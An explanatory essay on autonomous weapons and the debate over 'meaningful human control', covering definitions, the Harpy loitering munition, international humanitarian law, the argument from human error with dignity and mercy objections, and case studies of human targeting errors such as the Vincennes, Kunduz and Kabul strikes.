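# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and the argument from human error

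## What are autonomous weapons, and why is human control demanded?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or attack radars. Since 2014, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. In November 2026, according to the news outlet Anews, they gave their experts a mandate for two more years of work but did not decide whether the result will be binding. Much of the dispute is about the phrase "meaningful human control", which many states have adopted without agreeing on what it means.

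### A definition by function

In any attack, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as the target, and engage it, which in military usage means applying force to it. With an autonomous weapon, the machine does the selecting and engaging. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this type, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the department kept its 2012 definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator".

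Autonomy in this sense has little to do with how clever the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treated the complexity of a machine and its relationship to a human controller as separate matters, and compared a mine with a toaster. Each works by a simple mechanical switch, and each does its job with no person involved once it is on. What differs is the job. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without any artificial intelligence, though AI may make its behaviour harder to predict or explain. (The Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive altogether, so policy draws the edge of the category as well as logic.)

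A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person at a ground station chooses the target and releases the weapon, even if the aircraft holds its course and altitude by itself.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition too. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" when the machine finds, tracks and ranks possible targets and presents them to an operator, as long as the operator decides which to attack. The operator may have seen very little before deciding. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has no picture of it, only radar data supplied by a computer, along with altitude, speed and the signals that identify friendly aircraft. They still count the choice as human because the pilot decides that this particular aircraft should be attacked.

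The US directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, and a weapon that attacks only that formation remains semi-autonomous. Selecting a type of target is not enough, because if the operator chooses "any tank of this model", the weapon selects which individual tanks to attack.

### A radar-hunting munition, from launch to impact

The Israeli Harpy is one of the simplest examples of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a brochure from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" against enemy radars. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International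 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains how munitions of this kind work when nobody steers them.

Before launch, people set the area in which the munition may attack and its flight path there. They may also program it to prioritize some kinds of radar over others. IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy without knowing where the target is. At launch, the operator knows the class of target, the boundaries of the search area and whatever reconnaissance has revealed about the ground inside it, but not whether a radar is there, which one the munition will strike, or when.

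The munition then flies to the area by satellite coordinates or a stored route. No new information about the target arrives during the flight, and the operator's information about the area gets older.

On arrival, the Harpy switches on its seeker, a sensor that searches for radar emissions. SIPRI gives the newer Harpy NG a loitering time of nine hours, long enough for a road to fill with refugees or for an air defence battery to move into a village. In autonomous mode, the operator cannot choose which emissions the weapon treats as targets.

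When the seeker detects a matching emission, the munition applies its stored priorities. If it finds no radar of the preferred kind, it should go on to a secondary one. This step is target selection as the definition uses the term, and no person takes part in it. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the person who launched the weapon knows only that it will engage targets of a certain class somewhere in a broad area.

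The munition then dives at the radar, and its warhead destroys both. The operator has to learn from another source what it hit. If a munition of this type finds no target, it usually destroys itself.

A person has made several decisions here, including that radars in this area, during these hours, are worth attacking at some risk to whatever is near them. But the person made those decisions in advance and in general terms. A radar emission carries little information about the radar's surroundings, so a seeker that detects such emissions would not detect a family sheltering beside the antenna.

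The Harpy's design is better documented than its use. IAI claims success in combat, but Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, note that it remains unclear whether forces have ever fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. According to SIPRI, Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in charge of each strike when it used the Harop, a later relative, in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016.

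### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself and nobody can intervene. The Harpy belongs to this last group while it is searching.

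Weapons with a human on the loop are the most common kind of autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 states in 2015 that had or were developing such defences, including the American Aegis and Patriot systems, which intercept missiles and aircraft. When a missile is incoming, a person has no time to approve each shot. This lack of time also limits the supervisor's power. Scharre and Horowitz concede that a supervisor may be unable to prevent the first mistaken engagement and may only manage to shut the system down before the next.

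The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. The same weapon may also operate under different degrees of human control. The Harop has one mode in which it searches for radars by itself and another in which an operator watches through its sensors and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

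The loop terms describe where a person stands in the sequence, but not how much the person knows, how long they have to think, or whether anyone would accept a refusal. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most of them as keeping a human in the loop. Bode and Watts argue, however, that sensor-based targeting may already make control over particular strikes "more nominal than meaningful". Control is nominal in this sense when it exists on paper but the person lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. The study relied on open sources, which Bode and Watts stress reveal little about what operators do.

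### Three rules, addressed to people

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing another time.

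The Harpy's operator has to apply these rules mostly before launch. The operator must be confident that the munition will not mistake a civilian radar for a military one, and must weigh the harm it could cause around a radar whose position may be unknown. The operator can take care mainly by keeping the search area small and the search short.

The rules apply to the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. The US directive likewise places the duty to comply with the law of war on the persons who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. In ChinaTalk's March 2026 interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 paper, also argued that the law requires human responsibility for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system.

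Whether the law also requires a human judgement about each target is more contentious. In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence wrote that an unmanned aircraft might one day fire based on its own sensors, without referring to a human authority. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm from weapons, disputed that reading in *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that proportionality requires a moral judgement rather than a calculation, because nobody can state the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. It added that the law draws its force from people who choose to comply when they could do otherwise, and that a machine built to comply makes no such choice.

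*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), adds a practical objection about distinction. Whether someone is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender can depend on tone of voice and body language, which people read because they can put themselves in the other's place. This objection is much stronger against weapons that attack people than against those that attack radars, and better sensors might weaken it. The memorandum also argues that a machine cannot grasp the value of the life it takes, so leaving the decision to it offends human dignity. Better sensors could not remove this moral objection. Germany took a similar position at the CCW meetings, calling human control over the decision to kill indispensable.

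This leaves open how close to the strike a human must make the judgement. A commander who sends a Harpy over an empty desert also makes a moral judgement, but an earlier and less specific one.

### How the phrase entered the debate

The British doctrine note was hard to reconcile with what ministers were telling Parliament. In March 2013 the defence minister Lord Astor assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 questioned this assurance a few weeks later, observing that some person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission and that this alone cannot be enough. It called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and outlined what this would require in information, human action and accountability. Article 36 (2015) later explained that "meaningful" control had to be more than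 "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which proposes replacing the term "meaningful human control", traces it to concern about weapons that could roam a wide battlespace for long periods without recourse to a human supervisor. That concern applies rather well to the Harpy.

Others soon used similar language. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* asked diplomats in Geneva what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks, and at what point control ceases to be meaningful.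 Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the CCW's expert meeting in 2014, and at least 27 in 2015.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that the phrase "meaningful human control" was being used without its last three words, "over individual attacks". Some speakers seemed to mean control over the weapon system, others control over its critical functions (selecting and engaging), and others control over each attack. A Harpy crew that sets the area and the priorities might have meaningful control over the weapon system but not over each attack.

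The looseness of the phrase "meaningful human control" probably helped it win support. A state could endorse it without giving up any weapon it owned, and a campaigner could read it as a ban. Elke Schwarz observed in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that advocates and opponents of the weapons both accepted some human control as vital, though they had no agreed definition of it. Schwarz herself doubts that such control is possible over AI-driven weapons, and the post does not state the ICRC's own position.

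### Two demands

Those who ask for human control generally want fewer wrongful attacks and a person who is accountable for each attack. With a rifle, these aims fit together fairly well, since a soldier who takes more care makes fewer mistakes and is also accountable for the shot. They may conflict when a machine selects the target. If engineers improve the Harpy's seeker until it almost never mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, wrongful attacks become rarer. But the operator still doesn't know which radar the munition will strike, so it is harder to say what the operator is accountable for. If an operator must instead approve every dive, that person can be held accountable, but more civilians may die if he or she makes more mistakes than the seeker.

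## Would fewer errors justify taking humans out of the decision?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that weapons should select targets themselves because the weapons would make fewer errors than people. This is the argument from human error, which some call the elimination of human error argument. Much of the debate is about whether machines would make fewer errors. Even if they would, supporters still have to explain why the machine should therefore make the choice.

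### The argument in steps

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known version of the argument from human error in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin starts from the poor record of human soldiers. He asks only that a machine behave better than the average soldier, not that it be morally perfect, and he gives several reasons to think it could. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It feels no anger and does not tire. It can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can.

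Even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept much of this. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns calls human compliance with IHL "appallingly low" and agrees that machines might avoid atrocities that people commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge.

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, makes a similar case but focuses less on psychology and more on equipment. It observes that commanders may in good faith mistake civilians for combatants, particularly when an armed group hides among the population, and that troops under fire have little time for precautions, which puts nearby civilians in greater danger. If a robot scouts ahead of the patrol, the soldiers can keep their distance and wait.

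Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. In war, people attack many civilians and civilian objects by mistake, and some people commit crimes.
2. Fear, anger, fatigue and poor information cause many of these attacks.
3. A machine feels no fear or anger, does not tire, and can combine sensor data faster than a person.
4. Therefore, in at least some situations, a machine that selects its own targets would carry out fewer wrongful attacks than people would.
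5. Whoever or whatever would carry out fewer wrongful attacks should select the targets.
6. Therefore, in those situations, the machine should select the targets.

Step 4 is a factual claim, and the earlier steps do not prove it. A machine that never panics may still mistake a tractor for a tank, so the argument's supporters need evidence about how machines perform as well as how people fail. Step 5 is a moral claim that supporters often leave unstated, perhaps because it seems obvious.

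The American paper supports steps 1 to 4 better than it supports the conclusion. It lists five ways technology could protect civilians, and most leave the choice of target with a person. Munitions can destroy or disable themselves once they have missed or are no longer needed. Software can search hours of surveillance video for signs of civilians. It can also estimate the damage from a planned strike in minutes, which once took planners hours or days.

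The paper's most striking example under the heading of automated targeting is about steering bombs to a target. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years, flying hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. People had chosen the bridge, and the new bombs were better at hitting it. Two other examples in the paper are closer to machine selection. One is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions whose sensors find and attack tanks, and the other is guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. But an army could have most of the benefits the paper lists and still have a person approve every attack.

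The American delegation wanted states to encourage these technologies instead of banning or stigmatising them, but it was not asking them to take humans out of the decision. A few months later, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) said that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, who should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

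### Mistakes, crimes and the people who remain

Autonomous weapons would not eliminate human error. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defends these weapons in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He gives the example of a weapon that fires whenever a camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95%. People chose and labelled the stored images and set the 95% threshold, and a commander decided where to send the weapon. Any of these people can make a mistake, and a mistake in the software will recur in every weapon that runs it.

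The defensible claim is that machines would reduce error, and Heyns thinks it would be unfair to ask more of them. He proposes comparing machines with people in the same situation, and imagines experts who examine the results of attacks and try to tell whether a person or a machine selected the targets. Where machines consistently do as well as people or better, he would call their targeting proper.

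Error rates should be compared in the same situation, because a commander could learn almost nothing about a weapon's reliability in a crowded street from its low error rate against warships on the open sea. Heller accepts this in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to his critics. He expects that machines may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but concedes that in dense cities this may take decades or never happen.

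Supporters also tend to conflate two kinds of wrongful attack. A soldier who shoots a farmer because he mistakes a shovel for a rifle has made a targeting error, since he would not have fired had he known the facts. If he shoots the farmer to avenge a dead friend, he knows whom he is shooting and is committing a crime, not making an error. The American paper deals with targeting errors, while Arkin's robots are supposed to help with both.

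Better sensors might well save the farmer with the shovel. The farmer killed in revenge is a harder case, because an angry person can still use a machine that feels no anger. Heller himself insists that an autonomous weapon does not really decide anything and only carries out its operator's intentions. If so, a commander who wanted to punish a village could set the weapon to attack it, and it would carry out an order that a soldier might refuse. Autonomous weapons could therefore prevent some of the crimes that soldiers commit on their own, but also remove an obstacle to the crimes that commanders order. Which effect would be larger surely depends on the army.

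### Permitted, required or wrongly forbidden

Supporters also draw conclusions of quite different strength from the same facts.

The most modest claim is that armies may use autonomous weapons. For this, Heller asks only that the weapon comply with international humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers would in the particular combat situation. The state that wants to use the weapon must show that it meets this standard.

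According to *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), some legal scholars go further and argue that the law might in some conditions require autonomous weapons, with or without meaningful human control. The duty to take precautions could support such a requirement. If a commander could send either a machine or a squad of soldiers, and knows that the machine would hit fewer civilians, sending the squad looks like a failure to take a feasible step to spare civilians. But the commander would need good evidence of a real difference, and the machine would have to be available. Requiring every army to buy one would go much further.

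The boldest conclusion is that a rule of human control is wrong because it leads to more deaths. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, came fairly close to this when it recommended that the CCW talks focus on reducing inadvertent engagements rather than on processes such as human control. Heller says more bluntly that people should be in the loop if and only if we cannot trust the weapons.

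A rule of human control would still let soldiers use sensors and software, so a machine that selects targets by itself should be compared with a person who selects them with a machine's help, not with an unaided soldier. Marta Bo, a legal scholar, points out that many states are pairing people with machines. In his reply to her objections, Heller says that some armies will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers, and that people sometimes ignore a machine's advice when they should take it. He may be right, but an opponent of the rule would have to show that the machine does better alone than with a person in charge.

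A general rule that an operator must always select the target might be justified even if some weapons make fewer wrongful attacks without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accurate weapon makes 6 wrongful attacks in every 1,000 when it selects targets by itself, and 8 when an operator selects them with its help. A cruder weapon makes 20 by itself and 12 with an operator. The rule adds 2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 with the accurate weapon and prevents 8 per 1,000 with the crude one. If armies use both weapons equally often, the rule reduces wrongful attacks overall.

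Exempting accurate weapons from a ban would be better still if anyone could reliably identify them, but every army has a reason to say that its own weapons deserve the exemption. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, warn that optimistic forecasts come mostly from companies with a financial interest in selling the technology, and Heller agrees on this point. So someone who cares only about reducing harm could accept that some autonomous weapons outperform people and still prefer a rule that forbids them all.

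### Dignity

Suppose that in some kind of fighting an autonomous weapon makes fewer wrongful attacks than people do, even people with good technical help, and that everyone can verify this. Heyns argues that once we know machines can target properly, we still have to ask whether they should hold the power of life and death over people. He answers that they should not, even if they could save many lives.

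Heyns thinks that killing a person is so grave that a human should decide each time whether to do it. A machine, which is "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to that decision however accurate it is. He also thinks that the person targeted becomes an object for the machine to destroy and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, because no human is there to hear the appeal.

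Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), argue that programming a machine to kill people violates Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that any system of justice for human beings depends on human reason, so nobody can hand justice over to an automatic process.

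These objections, too, have much less force against a Harpy that dives at an unattended radar.

Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, observe that the major supporters of a ban put the danger to civilians first, and urge them to put dignity first instead. This is good tactical advice because engineers may one day produce a weapon that reliably distinguishes civilians from combatants. Such a weapon would weaken a campaign based on the inability to make that distinction, but it would not affect an objection based on dignity.

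But this argument depends on autonomous weapons being special in some way, and Heller doubts that they are. He argues that people who complain of machines "deciding" to kill are treating the machine as a person. The weapon follows rules that humans chose about which people and objects to attack, so a human has still decided to kill, just earlier and in more general terms.

The ICRC finds this generality troubling. In a paper that Heller quotes, it argues that the person who activates the weapon does not apply their intention to each attack, because they do not know exactly what it will strike, where, or when. Heller replies that armed forces have used weapons like this for decades without much ethical protest. For example, a helicopter crew that detects a submarine by sonar can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which then seeks any submarine within range. Gunners also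 fire barrages to fill an area, without aiming at any particular person.

The reply is strong. It is hard to see why a soldier should find it more degrading to die from a weapon that identified him correctly than from a shell fired at a map square. A defender of dignity can say that the shelling was wrong too, but would then have to condemn much of ordinary warfare. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes the difficulty more formally. Opponents need to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always conflicts with human dignity, and they have struggled to agree on one.

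Asaro's appeal to justice has a similar problem. A defendant may reasonably want a human judge even if a computer would convict fewer innocent people. But soldiers get no hearing before the enemy attacks them, whether a person or a machine selects the target.

Heller objects more broadly that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he intends. Few real soldiers in a firefight reflect on the gravity of killing, since most are trying to stay alive. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) likewise asks whether respect for the target is a real requirement or a romantic notion, since nobody demands that soldiers reflect this way each time they fire.

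The argument from human error works well against anyone who says that people will obey the law better than machines. It works less well against Heyns, who already thinks that soldiers' compliance is appalling. He can say that soldiers ought to take killing seriously, even though they often fail to, and that a machine cannot try. But if the machine really is more accurate, he has to defend keeping humans in the decision even though more civilians will die.

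### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky accept Heller's point that it is unclear what separates a soldier's decision to fire from the decision of those who programmed and deployed the weapon. They also assume that machines could comply with IHL better than people. But they object that a soldier can choose not to fire when the law would allow it.

The philosopher Michael Walzer made famous an episode from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, and a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature.

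An autonomous weapon that recognised an enemy soldier would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that once a machine replaces the attacker, nobody involved can reasonably hope for a different outcome, and that this hope is part of human dignity. They add that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Soldiers and commanders use this permission selectively, whereas machines might attack every lawful target, all the time.

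Human Rights Watch had earlier warned that autonomous weapons would undermine "essential non-legal safeguards for civilians" (quoted in Schmitt and Thurnher, *Out of the Loop*, 2013). Shany and Shereshevsky are more concerned with enemy soldiers, whom the law protects much less.

Heller answers that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to be cruel, so anyone who counts the times a soldier spared an enemy must also count the times a soldier deliberately killed a civilian. He adds that mercy can do harm. The man with the trousers may have been carrying a message, as Orwell supposed, and the message may have got other people killed.

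Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid the first of these replies by basing their case on choice rather than compassion. They would value the possibility that a soldier holds fire even on a whim. But that whim seems valuable because it spares a life. If a soldier shot a prisoner on a whim, few people would see any value in his having had the choice.

The legal point holds up better, but it has limits. A commander can tell a machine to do less than the law allows, for instance to ignore soldiers who are running away, so some discretion moves up the chain of command. But the commander cannot foresee every detail that might make a soldier hold fire, such as a running man holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. The evidence that soldiers spare lawful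 targets is also only a handful of stories. These show that it happens but not how often, so the rate can't be compared with a machine's lower rate of error.

Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, criticises arguments of this kind for relying on moral rights of combatants that IHL does not contain. The law gives an enemy who surrenders a right to live, but not an enemy who merely looks ridiculous. When Orwell spared such a man, he did more than the law required. It is harder to decide whether an army does wrong by making such mercy impossible than whether the man had a right to it.

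### The victim's point of view

Schwarz and Renic object that AI systems make unpredictable errors that are built into how the systems work. Heller questions whether this matters to the civilians who are killed. He sees no moral argument against using an AI system if its unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers do.

The best point in favour of the argument from human error is that fewer errors would protect civilians. A woman in a village near the front may know only that troops will attack somewhere nearby. If machines are less likely to kill her by mistake, she has a strong reason to prefer them, and it would be odd to tell her that she must accept a higher risk so that enemy soldiers can be killed by humans. She might also want someone to answer for her death, but she would probably care more about staying alive.

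A conscript on the other side may see more accurate weapons differently. He is a lawful target, so they put him in more danger, and his best hope may be a soldier who hesitates. His claim is weaker than the villager's because the law protects only her from deliberate attack. But he can also be a victim of the war, even though killing him would not count as an error.

Fewer errors do not even guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Suppose, again with invented figures, that soldiers attack 80 out of 100 lawful targets and also kill 5 civilians by mistake. Machines attack all 100 and kill only 2 by mistake. If one bystander dies in every ten lawful attacks, the soldiers kill 8 more civilians and the machines 10 more. The totals are 13 civilians with soldiers and 12 with machines. The machines make less than half as many errors, yet they save one civilian and kill 20 more enemy combatants. (If the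 extra attacks ended the war sooner, the comparison could swing back towards the machines.)

Autonomous weapons may also make wars more frequent. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to them, because a democracy that risks fewer of its own soldiers and expects to kill fewer civilians may find it easier to go to war. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so the objection is really to modern warfare. This is a fair defence against singling out autonomous weapons, but it does not help a civilian caught in a war that happened only because these weapons made it easier to start.

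The error rate alone doesn't tell someone who wants fewer deaths enough to decide, and those who defend human control for the sake of dignity or mercy need to say how many deaths they would accept to preserve it. Heyns would refuse full autonomy even if it saved many lives. Shany and Shereshevsky allow that machines might outperform people so dramatically, and reduce suffering so much, that the case for human control no longer holds. They do not say how large the difference would have to be, though one civilian in 13 would presumably not be enough.

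## Do autonomous weapons make fewer targeting errors than people?

Nobody can yet say in general whether autonomous weapons make fewer targeting errors than people, because no armed force appears to have published error rates for both in the same kind of fighting. The public evidence is mostly investigations into particular disasters, some research on why soldiers kill civilians, and the short combat record of a few highly automated systems. It shows clearly that people make many targeting errors, but much less clearly that a machine would have avoided them, since in several of the best-known cases it would have had the same wrong information.

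### Four human errors

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that about seven minutes passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire, and that the captain knew of a possible threat for roughly the last four.

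The ship's Aegis system accurately recorded the airliner climbing steadily. But a crew member kept reporting, eventually yelling, that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Navy medical staff suggested that the crew member had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit.

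The equipment contributed too. The device that reads aircraft identification signals did not follow the airliner automatically, and an operator had pointed it at the airfield, so it may have picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet. When the captain asked about the old number, he was given accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

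A machine that took altitude straight from the radar would not have made the altitude error, but it might still have fired. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude reports alone had been decisive. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings, and Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. A machine programmed to fire under those conditions could also have shot down a climbing airliner. An officer aboard the nearby USS Sides noticed the steady climb and the lack of an F-14's emissions, and correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian. He did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

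On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that they had mistaken for Iraqi Hinds, killing all 26 people aboard. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, someone aboard an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s from the same aircraft did not know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

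Software that gave both controllers the same information could have prevented the breakdown in communication. It would have helped both the pilots and an autonomous fighter. Without it, an autonomous fighter would have had to tell one kind of helicopter from another by itself, which the pilots failed to do.

The attack on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, looks easier to prevent. On 3 October 2015 the crew of an American gunship fired on a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people (Garamone, *Centcom Commander*, 2016). The crew had meant to attack an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) attributes the attack to human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and lists fatigue as a further factor. Neither the aircrew nor the soldiers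 they were supporting knew the building was a hospital.

American forces keep a no-strike list, a database of places they should not attack. After Kunduz, they began loading it into aircraft systems before take-off so that crews would rely less on messages during the flight. The approved recommendations in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) also call for a written procedure for using the list and getting separate intelligence systems to work together. A computer that compared the gunship's aim with the hospital's coordinates could have warned the crew in time, but it would have been checking a target that people had chosen.

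The fourth attack was a US drone strike on a white Toyota in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Days earlier, a suicide bombing at the airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the drone operators believed the car carried Islamic State fighters and explosives. The man they were following, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

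The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed the drone strike on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, and The Intercept (2021) noted that the operators had eight hours of surveillance in which to misread evidence this way. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a child was visible on the video minutes before the strike.

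Software that searched the video for children might have spotted this one and stopped the attack, but it would have helped less with the suspicion about Ahmadi. An autonomous weapon told to attack the white Toyota would have done so. If the operators had instead told it to look for behaviour typical of a bomber, the result would have depended on whether the people who defined that behaviour had considered an aid worker's errands. Said warned against drawing wider lessons from a "very unique" strike, though Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* found it hard not to draw them.

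A weapon that works perfectly can still hit the wrong target if the intelligence is bad. In May 1999 an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, so more accurate guidance would not have prevented the mistake.

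### How soldiers misidentify civilians

Larry Lewis, who asked diplomats in a CNA paper to concentrate on outcomes, drew on years of research into American operations. He found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. It was as common a cause as being near a lawful target, which people often assume is why civilians die.

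In May 2011 American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar Province mistook a group of girls collecting grass for men preparing an attack. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for the previous week, and the soldiers saw figures digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over her back, but it was a sickle. None wore a headscarf, because the girls had taken theirs off to carry the grass, which was for their animals. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four.

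This case is good evidence for the argument from human error, because a robot with no fear for itself could have waited or gone closer. But its cameras would have recorded the same bare heads and piece of metal, and whether it did better would depend on how its designers had built it to interpret them.

In Uruzgan in February 2010, a Predator drone followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours while analysts elsewhere studied the video. The analysts told the drone's crew that there were children, but they had no direct way to communicate with the troops on the ground who decided on the attack, and those troops never heard about the children. The analysts' descriptions were also generally less alarming than those the crew passed on. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, and there were 23 civilian casualties. Better communications might have prevented the attack, even with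 people still making every decision.

If about half of the casualties came from misidentification, as Lewis found, a machine that never misidentified anyone would not have prevented the other half unless it also chose better moments or smaller weapons.

People can also learn to make fewer errors. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned operations with more attention to civilians. It placed snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer bombs, and it studied normal daily life in an area before looking for anything suspicious. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to the mission. Lewis thinks this worked because it left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. A machine would therefore look better in a test against the soldiers of 2008 than in a test against soldiers with the later training and planning.

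### The Patriot in Iraq

The American Patriot air defence system comes closer to a combat test of machine selection. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts these two among 11 engagements in which the system treated its target as a ballistic missile. The two make up 18% of the total, but 11 engagements are far too few to establish a reliable rate.

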